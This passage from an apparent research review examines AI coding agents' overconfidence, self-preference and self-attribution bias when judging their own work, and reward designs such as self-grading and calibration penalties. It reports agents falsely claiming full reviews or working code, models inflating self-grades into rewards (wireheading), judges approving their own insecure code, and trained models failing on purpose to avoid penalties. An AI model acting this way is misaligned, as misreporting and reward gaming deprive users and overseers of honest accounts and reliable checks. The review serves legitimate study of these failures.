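p × $1 − (1 − p) × $1 = (2p − 1) dollars.

An agent that believes it has a 73% chance of success expects to gain $0.46 per contract. If its true chance is 35%, it loses an average of $0.30 per contract. With Gemini's figures of 77% and 22%, the agent expects to gain $0.54 but loses an average of $0.56. With Claude's 61% and 27%, it expects to gain $0.22 but loses an average of $0.46.

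An inflated forecast leads to the wrong decision only when the break-even chance of success lies between the agent's true chance, here 35%, and its forecast, here 73%. If a failure cost only $0.25, accepting would be profitable at any chance above 20%, so the agent would still make about $0.19 per contract on average. If a failure cost $9, accepting would be profitable only above 90%, so the agent would decline whether it believed its chance was 35% or 73%.

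Correcting the average prediction would stop the losses but wouldn't produce a profit, because an agent that predicted a 35% chance of success on every $1 contract would decline them all.

Accurate forecasts would also help people misuse agents. Barkan and colleagues point out that a failed step in a cyberattack can alert the victim, so an agent that knew which steps would fail would be more dangerous. Agents' overconfidence currently limits this risk somewhat.

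### Are the tests right?

An agent can look overconfident because the tests reject correct work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) reports an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the 731), and experienced software engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

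Many of these tasks have tests that check for details the instructions never mention. An agent that solves such a task correctly is right to be confident, even though the benchmark records a failure. If the 100 tasks that Kaddour and colleagues used are typical, about 30 of them are broken. How much this affects the results depends on what the agents did on those 30.

| Treatment of the broken tasks | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
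|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the published results | 35% success, gap of 38 points | 22%, 55 points | 27%, 34 points |
| Assume all 30 were failures, and leave them out | 50%, 23 points | 31%, 46 points | 39%, 22 points |
| Assume all 30 were failures, and count them as successes | 65%, 8 points | 52%, 25 points | 57%, 4 points |

The last row would almost remove the problem for GPT and Claude, but it is the most generous correction possible, because it assumes that agents that fail at least half of the sound tasks did perfect work on every broken one. The middle row seems fairer, although it assumes that the average forecast was the same on the sound tasks as on all 100. It may still be too generous, because it treats every broken task as a recorded failure. Newer models pass 80.3% of the benchmark, so they must pass at least a third of the broken tasks.

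Some errors in the benchmark also favour the agents. OpenAI's engineers thought that in 9.4% of all the tasks, the most common fault was tests that check too little, which lets incomplete work pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Correcting for these problems would widen the gaps again.

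Broken tests can also make an agent's discrimination look worse than it is. In the most generous case, 30 of GPT's 65 recorded failures were really successes. If its forecasts for those 30 resembled its forecasts for its other successes, a true AUROC of 0.65 would be measured as about 0.58, which is what GPT scored on the forecasts it made after the work. Its forecasts may therefore be somewhat more useful than they seem, though still far from reliable.

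SWE-bench Verified, which Barkan and colleagues used for their long tasks, has similar faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because an older OpenAI model had not solved them consistently. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had serious flaws, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. Counting every flawed task as a success would therefore reduce an agent's overconfidence by at most 16 percentage points.

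Another flaw in this benchmark makes agents look less overconfident. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original solutions or the exact wording of some tasks, so they had probably seen this material in training. This raises their success rates above what they would achieve on new work. If they made the same forecasts there, they would be more overconfident than the benchmark suggests.

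### Newer models

Companies have since replaced all the models in both experiments. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) comes closest to replicating those experiments with newer models. The researchers asked three models to forecast their own success before each of 189 tasks done by typing commands into a computer, and had each model attempt every task 32 times. GLM-5.2 was one of the strongest models that anyone could download. The other two, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, were small enough to run on a personal computer.

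All three models were overconfident on both sets of tasks. The last column compares the number of failures each model's forecasts implied with the number that occurred.

| Tasks | Model | Success rate | Average forecast | Overconfidence | Expected failures as a share of actual failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier set | GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 13 points | 52% |
| | Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 22 points | 51% |
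| | Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 38 points | 34% |
| Harder set | GLM-5.2 | 62% | 77% | 15 points | 60% |
| | Tmax-9B | 32% | 56% | 24 points | 65% |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 22% | 63% | 41 points | 48% |

Suvarna and colleagues conclude that small models are less well calibrated, but part of the difference comes from their lower success rates, which leave more room for overconfidence. An agent that succeeds 22% of the time can be overconfident by up to 78 points, compared with 27 points for one that succeeds 73% of the time. The last column adjusts for this, and by that measure GLM-5.2 does no better than Tmax-9B. Tmax-9B is Qwen3.5-9B with further training on this kind of work, so size can't explain the difference between those two models.

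Averages can hide large forecasting errors on individual tasks. Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both forecast an 88% chance of successfully building a web service that checks users' credentials. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

GLM-5.2 was also better than the small models at recognising good work once it was finished. Suvarna and colleagues gave each model 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at the same task and let it choose one. On the easier set, random choices would succeed 42% of the time and perfect choices would succeed 85% of the time. GLM-5.2's choices succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 54% to 55% for the small models. As models become more capable, their ability to judge finished work may therefore improve faster than their ability to predict success.

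Older evidence also gives some reason to expect more capable models to predict their own success better. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, asked four models, including GPT-4o, how well they would predict unknown entries in tables of data, a task that did not involve acting as agents. Stronger models anticipated their performance better. Even so, asking a model to rate its own skill was comparatively unreliable, and the spread of its actual predictions was a better indicator of how well it would do.

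### False claims of completion

Most users never ask an agent for a probability of success. They read its final message, which usually says whether the work is done. Writing that message honestly should be easier than forecasting, since the agent has a record of every file it opened and every test it ran.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) compared such messages with the records. The researchers gave 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, five jobs that required reading a whole collection of files, such as checking a billing service for security problems. All the files together were short enough for each model to process at once. The researchers counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file.

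In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. It falsely claimed a full review in 52.8% of these incomplete runs, failed to mention the gap in another 27.5%, and admitted it in 19.6%. The share of incomplete runs with a misleading report ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. There was no sign that more capable models in the Claude or GPT family reported gaps more honestly.

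Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the faults that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 77%, but their users knew to look further.

These jobs involved many files and scattered evidence because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates don't apply to agents' work in general. The result does make it harder to attribute overconfidence to missing information. An agent may have no way of knowing whether hidden tests will pass, but in these jobs its own record contained the evidence that it had not finished. Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards the appearance of completion, but they did not test this.

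The makers of these models recognise the problem. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's safety reports for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the undesirable behaviours found in coding work.

Admissions of failure seem much more reliable than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared coding agents' final reports with the records of their work. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed the work was complete. In most cases where an agent had built something new, it said the code worked or that it had verified it, although the final version had never run. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. With so few reports, up to about 13% of such admissions could still be wrong, but a user can reasonably believe admissions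 of failure while checking claims of success.

Reports from everyday use show the same tendency. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) collected 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Of these, 69.3% overstated the success of the work. We can't use this sample to estimate how often agents make false claims, because it includes only those that users challenged. Some agents may also have withdrawn correct claims under pressure.

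### Stopping to ask

Overestimating its chance of success makes an agent less likely to ask the user a question or decline to submit its work. If an agent's forecasts range from 60% to 95%, a rule to ask whenever its confidence is below 50% will never apply, even if the agent fails most of the time.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tested three methods for deciding when an agent should ask for clarification. In all three, the agent's stated confidence was consistently higher than its success rate but still useful for ranking tasks, so a developer could have the agent ask about those in which it is least confident. Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts before starting work averaged 99%, so they would have varied too little to be of much use for ranking.

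Some agents seem never to decline a task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an analysis by Mehta of 1,750 runs by four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work every time but solved only 44% of the tasks. Most of the models also changed correct code that they should have left alone. This is one person's analysis of a small set of tasks, so it can't show how common the behaviour is, but it does show why tests should include tasks that an agent ought to decline.

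### What would settle whether the problem shrinks with capability

Overconfidence will shrink on any fixed set of tasks as agents improve, because an agent that always succeeds can't be overconfident. This doesn't help users much, since they tend to give better agents harder work. A fair comparison would give each model tasks on which it succeeds about half the time. Researchers could run several generations of one company's models, use early attempts to choose these tasks for each model, and then collect forecasts and results from new attempts. If newer models' average forecasts are closer to 50%, their self-knowledge has improved. If all generations still forecast 75%, the smaller gaps between forecasts and results on existing benchmarks come only from higher success rates.

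About 400 tasks per model would be enough to detect a ten-point difference in overconfidence. People would have to check the tests first, since faults like those in SWE-bench Pro could produce a gap of that size on their own. The tasks would also have to be new, so that no model had seen the solutions.

Each agent should attempt every task several times, so that its ability to recognise a hard task can be measured separately from its ability to recognise a bad attempt. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) found that a small model trained on its own results learned to identify from the first step which tasks it would fail, but had more trouble telling its good attempts at a task from its bad ones.

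Companies that run agents could test the same question on real work. They could record how often each generation of agents stops to ask, how often it claims to have finished, and what independent reviewers find when they check a random sample of its work. A newer agent that asks less often may have become more competent or more overconfident. If reviewers find fewer faults in the work it submitted without asking, and the tasks were equally hard, greater competence is the more likely explanation.

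## Whether agents judge their own work too kindly

An agent that overrates its own code may be generally overconfident and overrate everyone's code. The models that Kaddour and colleagues tested, for example, also gave inflated forecasts for each other's work. Two other faults can also inflate a model's verdict on its own work. Self-preference is the tendency to rate its own outputs above comparable outputs from others. Self-attribution bias is the tendency to rate the same output more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own.

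Any of the three can occur without the other two. Suppose that 40% of patches (proposed changes to a program) work, whoever writes them, and that three judges give these average forecasts:

| Judge's only fault | Own patch, in a fresh conversation | Another model's patch, in a fresh conversation | Own patch, as the judge's earlier turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Self-preference | 40% | 20% | 40% |
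| Self-attribution bias | 20% | 20% | 40% |

The first judge overrates every patch by 30 points, so it doesn't favour its own. The second rates its own patches accurately but underrates equally good ones from another model. The third underrates every patch in a fresh conversation, but in the original conversation its bias happens to raise its forecast to the correct level. Moving its reviews to a fresh conversation would remove the bias but make its average forecast less accurate.

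### Why a model might prefer its own answers

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) distinguished self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own outputs, from self-recognition, its ability to tell them from those of people or other models. They used "self" to mean only the same underlying model and did not claim that it has any notion of itself. In their tests on news summaries, models that were better at recognising their own summaries also preferred them more strongly.

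Wataoka and colleagues (2024) proposed that a model could prefer its own text without recognising it. They found that model judges gave higher scores to text they assigned a higher probability, and a model usually assigns a high probability to its own text. If this explanation is right, the model should also favour another writer with a similar style.

A judge may also prefer its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested eleven models on mathematics problems, factual questions and short programs, all with checkable answers. Each judge compared its own answer with another model's. On the mathematics problems where only one of the two was right, when Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer, that answer was correct about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time.

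These figures are compatible because the model was seldom wrong. Suppose a model wrote the right answer in 95 of 100 such pairs, and chose its own answer in 94 of those and in 4 of the 5 it got wrong. Its choice of itself would be correct in 94 of 98 cases, but it would miss four of its five mistakes. Those misses hardly matter to someone comparing two models, but they matter a great deal to someone relying on the agent to catch its own errors.

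### How much of this is plain error

A model that can't solve a problem may also be bad at recognising the solution, so the 86% doesn't prove favouritism. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and having the judge choose again. If the judge picks the wrong answer just as often, then having written the original one made no difference to its choices.

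In their version of the mathematics test, Qwen2.5-72B favoured its own wrong answers 54% of the time and other models' wrong answers 34% of the time. That leaves 20 percentage points of self-preference, measured on only 20 problems. When they reproduced four earlier studies, plain misjudgement accounted for about 90% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant.

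The control reversed the finding on news summaries. On one set of articles, GPT-4 favoured its own inferior summaries about 49% of the time and other models' inferior summaries about 67% of the time. This is weak evidence that GPT-4 judged its own summaries more harshly, because there were only 59 examples and GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, but it does undermine the original claim that GPT-4 favoured its own summaries.

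### Measurements on newer models

Some self-preference remains in newer models, even when the criteria leave no room for taste. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had models judge whether code would pass particular tests. They looked only at tests that the code failed, and calculated

share of its own failures that the judge marks as passed / share of unrelated models' failures that it marks as passed.

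The ratio compares how often a judge wrongly passes its own failures with how often it wrongly passes other models' failures. A judge that is equally lenient with every model, including itself, scores 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.8 and GPT-5 scored 20, although GPT-5's verdicts were 97% accurate overall. A good judge can have a high ratio. For example, a judge that wrongly passes 0.5% of other models' failures and 10% of its own has a ratio of 20 but still catches 90% of its own failures.

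The ratio may also exaggerate favouritism, because GPT-5 failed mostly on tests it found hard, where its judgement is probably worse too. Pombal and colleagues partly answer this objection by reporting that self-preference persists after they control for difficulty and the judge's quality. On a set of simple instructions such as "use no commas", GPT-5's ratio was 1.5, with a confidence interval from 0.5 to 2.5, so it may have had no self-preference there.

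Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed the influence of writing style by having ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each choose 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200 sentences. The models then rated all the selections from 1 to 7 without being told who had made them. GPT-5.5 rated its own selections 0.86 points higher than the others, while Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.67 points lower.

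Most judges gave good selections high scores, so these gaps aren't necessarily favouritism. Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. The average self-preference then fell to 0.003 points. But an alternative analysis of all ten judges showed large differences between them, so an average near zero is little reassurance to a company that uses only one.

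Chae and colleagues also treat their result as evidence against the familiarity explanation, because each model had recognisable habits of selection and didn't favour them. But the sentences were the same for everyone, so the experiment can't show whether familiar wording would have mattered.

### The same action in a different place

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) kept the action fixed and changed where it appeared. In the baseline, the model received the action in the user's message in a new conversation. In the "previous turn" version, the action appeared as something the model had already done, and the user then asked for a rating. In the "same turn" version, the model produced the action and rated it in a single reply.

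They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all from 2025 or earlier, on four sets of coding and tool-use tasks:

| Task | What the judge rated |
|---|---|
| Fixing real bugs in software projects | Whether the patch was correct |
| Writing code in projects that contained misleading instructions | Security risk, and whether to approve the patch |
| 200 prepared computer-use situations, half of them with scam emails | Risk of the action |
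| Handling a company's email under pressure | Risk of the action, such as leaking a confidential document |

On the bug fixes, the baseline ratings, made in a fresh conversation, separated correct from incorrect patches almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. This fell to 0.92 when the patch was the model's previous turn and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated it in the same turn. The model therefore rated an incorrect patch above a correct one about 1 time in 100 at baseline and 11 times in 100 in the same turn. Ratings rose more for incorrect patches than for correct ones, so a stricter cut-off wouldn't fully solve the problem.

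For the security test, Khullar and colleagues kept only the cases where the model had followed the misleading instructions and written insecure code. In one setting, presenting this code as the judge's own work, rather than in a fresh conversation, made the judge five times as likely to approve it.

Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a confidential document as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but as 0 when the disclosure was its own action. Changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

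Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the security of code, and found that more reasoning didn't steadily reduce the bias. In research on self-preference, Chen and colleagues found that reasoning before the verdict made models less likely to choose their own wrong answers, but the benefit was inconsistent when Roytburg and colleagues added a control.

Telling the model who wrote the code had little effect. In fresh conversations, average ratings typically stayed within half a point out of 10 whether the prompt named the judge, another model or nobody as the author. The effect in the story experiment may have been similarly small. Selections labelled "your own" scored 0.43 points higher than those labelled as another model's, whoever had really made them. That is about 7% of the distance from 1 to 7, while half a point is 5% of a ten-point scale.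 If the effects do differ, one reason may be that story ingredients leave more room for opinion than insecure code does.

Telling a model that it wrote an argument can also turn it against its current answer. In *Who Flips?* (2026), seven models saw arguments against answers they had given. They changed their answers an average of 7.1 percentage points more often when told that the argument was their own from an earlier session. Models therefore seem to give more weight to whatever they are told they wrote, which isn't always the work under review.

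### Why tests on other models' work are misleading

A company that wants an agent to check its own work might first test it on patches with known results. This test can miss the bias if the agent didn't write the patches, even if the company inserts each one into the conversation as the agent's previous turn. In the bug-fixing experiment, the judge's AUROC stayed at 0.99 in both formats that presented another model's code as the judge's own. It fell only when the judge had written the code.

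The paper is inconsistent about whether GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge in parts of this comparison. If the judge changed, that could explain some of the gap between ratings of own and others' work. But Khullar and colleagues also compared many combinations of judge and author, and for code, ratings were inflated mostly when the two were the same model. The prepared computer-use situations were an exception, since ratings shifted even though no judge had produced the actions.

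Even without favoring its own work, an agent would probably catch another model's mistakes more easily than its own, because it is less likely to share the misunderstandings behind them. A cut-off based on other models' work can therefore let through too many of the agent's own mistakes. Suppose a company rejects every patch the agent rates below 6, because 95 of 100 faulty patches from other models score below 6. Of those 95, 20 score between 4.5 and 6. If the agent rates its own faulty patches 1.5 points higher, the check will let through 25 in 100 instead of the expected 5.

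### Separating bias from plain error

To measure each fault separately, researchers need faulty patches from the judge and from another model for the same tasks, preferably ones that fail the same tests. The judge should rate every patch both in a fresh conversation without an author's name and as its own earlier turn. Suppose the average ratings out of 10 are:

| Author of the faulty patch | Fresh conversation | Judge's earlier turn |
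|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Another model | 3.6 | 4.1 |

A perfect judge would give all of these patches 0, so the 3.6 points for another model's faulty patches are plain error. Self-preference adds 0.4 points (4.0 − 3.6), and self-attribution bias adds 2.0 (6.0 − 4.0). Another model's patch gains 0.5 points in the same position, so the remaining 1.5 of the 2.0 points depend on the judge having actually written the patch.

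The researchers should repeat this with correct patches. If those also gain 2.0 points, the judge still ranks patches equally well and only needs a higher cut-off. If they gain less, the judge has become worse at telling good work from bad. Hidden tests or people should decide which patches are faulty, since a model's decisions could be biased. The tasks must be hard enough that the judge often fails, or there will be too few mistakes to study, as with the 20 mathematics problems above.

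### What each remedy removes

Starting a fresh conversation for the review should remove the 2.0 points of self-attribution bias in this example. Khullar and colleagues recommend doing so, although a follow-up question in the same conversation takes less computation because the software can reuse earlier results. Some companies' tools already work this way, including the one described in *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026), which starts each reviewing agent without the conversation that produced the code.

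The benefit of reviewing in a fresh session was small in one direct test. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, documents and scripts and had a model look for them. Reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6% on F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that are real. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, a difference well within chance, and a second review in that session scored 21.7%. But Song planted the errors, so the model wasn't reviewing its own mistakes, and such tests tend to hide self-attribution bias.

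Using another model as the reviewer also removes direct self-preference. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a follow-up on the same material, combined one fresh review by the original model with one by GPT-5.4. Together they found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh reviews by the original model. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 weren't significantly worse than the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. A cheaper model from a different company did no better than the original model. Song discarded some results because of doubtful or failed records, so the study needs replication.

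A different model may still favour an agent's work if the two models are similar. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews earlier work which found that judges favoured models from their own family and models that behave similarly to them. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges from different families reduced self-preference without eliminating it.

When AI tools review agents' code, the reviewer is usually the same product that wrote it. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) identified 248,641 sets of proposed changes that an agent wrote and an AI tool reviewed. A different product took part in only 18% of those reviews. The same product can still use a fresh conversation or a different model for the review, so this doesn't show how many reviews were biased.

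Asking the reviewer to look for faults can counteract leniency, as it partly did for Kaddour and colleagues. Even a short prompt can help a model notice an error it already knows how to correct. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often missed an error in their own output that they would correct if it came from a user. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), this blind spot averaged 64.5% across fourteen open models, and adding the word "Wait" reduced it by 89.3%. But a prompt can't supply knowledge the model lacks, and a stricter reviewer may just reject more good work.

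None of these remedies removes plain error, which seems to be the largest problem for current coding agents. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026), ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, each reviewed 2,180 pieces of code without knowing who wrote them. Every faulty piece had a correct counterpart by the same author for the same request. Seven reviewers accepted 77% to 95% of the faulty code. The other three, all from OpenAI, were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. Overall, the verdicts were right 53% of the time.

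Self-preference can't explain this, because nine-tenths of the code came from other models. The faulty code was probably harder to judge than average, since the models that wrote it had already checked it and submitted it as finished. That may be why these results are so much worse than the AUROC of 0.99 in the bug-fixing experiment. But a second reviewer needs to find the faults those checks missed.

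Information from outside helped more. Cuadron and Gupta gave agents series of 20 requests, each building on the code from the previous ones. Without outside information, the agents completed 51% of the series on average. When hidden tests failed, telling the agents only that verification had failed and giving them one chance to repair the code raised this to 59%. The repairs also increased, by 3 to 9 percentage points, the share of series in which a working feature broke.

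In further tests with two of the models, naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of rejection without explanation. When Cuadron and Gupta had the outside check wrongly reject one correct submission in ten, the completion rate fell by at most 2 points, but wrongly rejecting half of them eliminated most of the gain.

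## What happens when the verdict affects the agent

In those tests, a model generally gained nothing by approving its own faulty code. In training or in use, however, an agent's verdict on itself can determine its reward, its next task or whether anyone uses it, which creates a conflict of interest even if the agent doesn't want anything.

Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning. The model produces many responses, a program gives each one a number called a reward, and training makes responses with high rewards more likely. The truck's software might forecast its chance of success as 40% at some times and 90% at others, more or less at random. If the designers use the forecast itself as the reward, training will make forecasts of 90% more common, and later forecasts of 100%.

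If an agent grades its own work from 0 to 1 and receives that grade as its reward, its best policy is to report 1 every time. The reward doesn't depend on the quality of the work, so training gives the agent no incentive to do the work well.

### Making an honest forecast pay

Designers can reward accuracy instead. Let y be 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let the agent pay a penalty of (r − y)², which is the Brier score for a single task. If the true probability of success is p, the expected penalty is

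p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, and (r − p)² is zero only when r equals p, so the agent's expected penalty is lowest when it reports the true probability.

A scoring rule is "proper" if no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the true probability. Some reasonable-looking penalties are not proper. If the penalty were just the gap between r and y, an agent that succeeds 35% of the time would have an expected penalty of 0.455 for forecasting 35% and only 0.35 for forecasting 0%. Training would push its forecasts towards 0% or 100%.

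Even a proper rule works only if someone other than the agent determines y. An agent that fills in both numbers can report r = 1 and y = 1 every time and avoid any penalty. The dispatcher can check whether the doughnuts arrived, but much of an agent's work is harder to check. If an agent can cheat on the check, the rule rewards it for correctly predicting that it will pass, whether or not the work is good.

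### Letting the agent set its own reward

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) tests what happens when the grade a model gives itself is also its reward. Wireheading means manipulating the measurement of a reward instead of doing the task. The term comes from experiments in the 1950s in which rats compulsively stimulated their brains' pleasure centres through electrodes.

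Africa and Ting first prove when wireheading pays. They assume that one action always earns the maximum reward of 1 and is always available, while honest work earns at most h on average, where h is less than 1. An agent that manipulates at every step earns

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ),

where γ, as before, gives later rewards less weight. No policy can earn more. An agent that works honestly for one step and then does as well as possible earns at most h + γ/(1 − γ), which is lower by 1 − h. If honest work earns 0.4, each honest step costs the agent at least 0.6 in immediate reward, however much weight later rewards have. The proof is simple because the assumptions do most of the work. It doesn't show that training would lead a real model to discover the manipulation.

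To find out, Africa and Ting trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds per run. The tasks were classifying film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. There were three versions of the training:

| Version | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An external measure of the work |
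| "Honest" | Yes | The same external measure |
| "Selfgrade" | Yes | The model's own grade |

The last two versions used the same prompts, so a difference between them should come from what the grade controlled.

When Llama graded its own summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95, but the external measure of its work stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control version. Grade inflation, the average grade minus the external measure, was about 0.92 on summaries when grades set the reward and 0.55 when they didn't. On film reviews, it was only about 0.20 when grades set the reward. When they didn't, inflation was close to zero or negative on film reviews and arithmetic.

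The remaining 0.55 is hard to interpret. The external measure for summaries was ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. A good summary in different words scores badly, so a model that gave it a fair grade of 0.75 could seem to be inflating by 0.55. The comparison between versions is more reliable, but part of the difference in inflation may reflect worse summaries. If the external measure was 0.20 in the "Honest" version, as in the control, then the lower score of 0.05 in the "Selfgrade" version accounts for 0.15 of the 0.37 difference.

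Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that more capable models may treat good work and inflated grades as two sources of reward, but correct answers earned no extra reward in this version. Mistral could probably already do single-digit arithmetic, and the reward didn't discourage correct answers.

The direction of these results probably carries over to larger models, because the incentive doesn't depend on model size. The figures probably don't carry over, because the two models tested had 7 to 8 billion parameters and writing a high number is about the easiest form of manipulation. Africa and Ting note that a larger model might resist the incentive or exploit it more subtly. Their "Honest" version removed the reward for inflating grades but didn't add one for accurate grades, so it can't show how honest a model could become with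 the right training.

### Rewarding confidence or agreement

A model can also set its own reward without writing down a grade. Some training methods reward a model for being certain, or for giving its most common answer across several attempts. If six of ten attempts at a problem produce the answer 12 and four produce 15, the six earn the reward. People don't have to mark the answers, but if the right answer is 15, training reinforces the mistake.

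*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared methods of this kind and found that they all reinforce the answers the model already tended to give. With every method, performance rose at first and then collapsed. How soon it collapsed depended mainly on how well the model's initial confidence matched whether its answers were right. Training on a small set of problems avoided the collapse.

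*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) reports the same rise and collapse when training directly maximised a model's certainty. Training was stable when certainty only determined how strongly to reinforce each response relative to others. But He and colleagues found that the choice of method affected only when the collapse came. In their preliminary tests, a reward based on checks that are easier than solving the problem led to steady improvement. For instance, testing a proposed solution to an equation is easier than finding one.

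### Training for calibration

The Brier penalty encourages honest forecasts but doesn't, on its own, encourage good work. An honest forecaster's expected penalty is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of success, so the penalty is zero when either success or failure is certain. An autonomous truck can therefore get a perfect score by never leaving the depot and forecasting a 0% chance of delivery.

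Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, solve this by adding a reward for success. The total is y − (r − y)², and its expected value is

p² − (r − p)².

The best forecast is still r = p, which gives an expected reward of p². Since this rises with p, the agent does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that it is right. The same approach provably works with any proper scoring rule whose penalties are bounded, if the reward for success is large enough.

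The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed necessary paragraphs from many of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be uncertain. They trained another copy on 15,000 mathematics problems. For comparison, they trained models that earned a reward only for correct answers, and paired these with a separate assessor trained on their results.

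| Test | Method | Correct answers | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Reward for correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| | The same model with a separate assessor | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| | Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics | Reward for correct answers only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| | The same model with a separate assessor | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 |
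| | Reward for correctness and calibration | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

Calibration training made the models' forecasts much more accurate with almost no loss of correct answers. The reward mattered more than the instructions. Prompting the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained for calibration had an error of 0.09 even when instructed to skip the analysis.

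The separate assessor was just as well calibrated in mathematics and better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so these results don't show that an agent is its own best evaluator. However, the assessor requires running a second large model, and it generalised less well. On question sets unlike those used in training, its calibration error was 0.24 after training on HotpotQA and 0.33 after training on mathematics, compared with 0.21 and 0.25 for the models trained for calibration. Even these lower errors are too large for a dispatcher to accept a forecast from an unfamiliar setting as stated.

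### When the penalty is too heavy

The balance between the two parts of the reward is delicate. If the designers multiply the penalty by k, an honest forecaster's expected reward is p − kp(1 − p):

| True chance of success | Penalty only | Success minus the penalty (k = 1) | Success minus twice the penalty (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (fails on purpose) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
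| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 80% | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.48 |

With k = 2, an agent with a 30% chance of success does better by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and forecasting 0% than by trying.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, showed that models learn to do this. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B, an even smaller model, on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs missing. The table gives the share of correct answers:

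| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correct answers minus the penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correct answers minus twice the penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
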